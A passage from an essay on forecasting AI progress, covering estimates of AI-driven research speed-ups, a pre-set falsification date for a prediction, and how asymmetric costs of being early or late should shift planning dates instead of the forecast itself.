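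The speed-up column leads to a different conclusion. Cotra later estimated that research work at Anthropic was going four to nine times as fast with AI help, a range that includes the September figure of about 5. Greenblatt had expected that by early 2027 the speed-up would be about 2 and AI would succeed more often than not on tasks of one working day. AI had probably passed both marks by November 2026.

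The test was useful despite its mixed result. It showed that the link between the two columns was wrong, because the speed-up arrived without the long tasks that were supposed to produce it. A forecaster can now ask which of the two matters more for the final milestone, instead of stretching the whole timeline by one factor. Redwood Research also set the start of July 2027 as the point when an obvious lack of such systems would clearly falsify Anthropic's prediction. Such a test only works if someone fixes the steps in advance, since it's always possible to find a measure afterwards that seems to be on schedule.

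### The costs of being early and late

Being early and being late rarely cost the same, and people often allow for this by moving the forecast itself. They should change the plan instead. Suppose a planner wants to have something ready when a milestone arrives. Every month of being ready too early costs E, and every month of being unprepared costs L. The cheapest date to aim for is the one at which

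chance that the milestone has already arrived = E ÷ (E + L)

People with different priorities can use the same corrected forecast for year-long projects but plan for different dates. A regulator for whom a month unprepared is nine times as bad as a month of waiting should aim for the 10th percentile, June 2028. If the two are equally bad, the median, November 2029, is best. A company that would lose nine times as much by dismantling a department too early as by keeping it too long should wait until the 90th percentile, October 2032.

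These plans would go wrong if the forecaster had already moved the dates earlier to be safe. Suppose the forecaster reported the 10th percentile as the median and shortened the rest of the distribution to match. The regulator would apply the same caution again and aim for October 2027, almost nine months earlier than the costs justify. The company, which needs to guard against acting too early, would dismantle its department years too soon.
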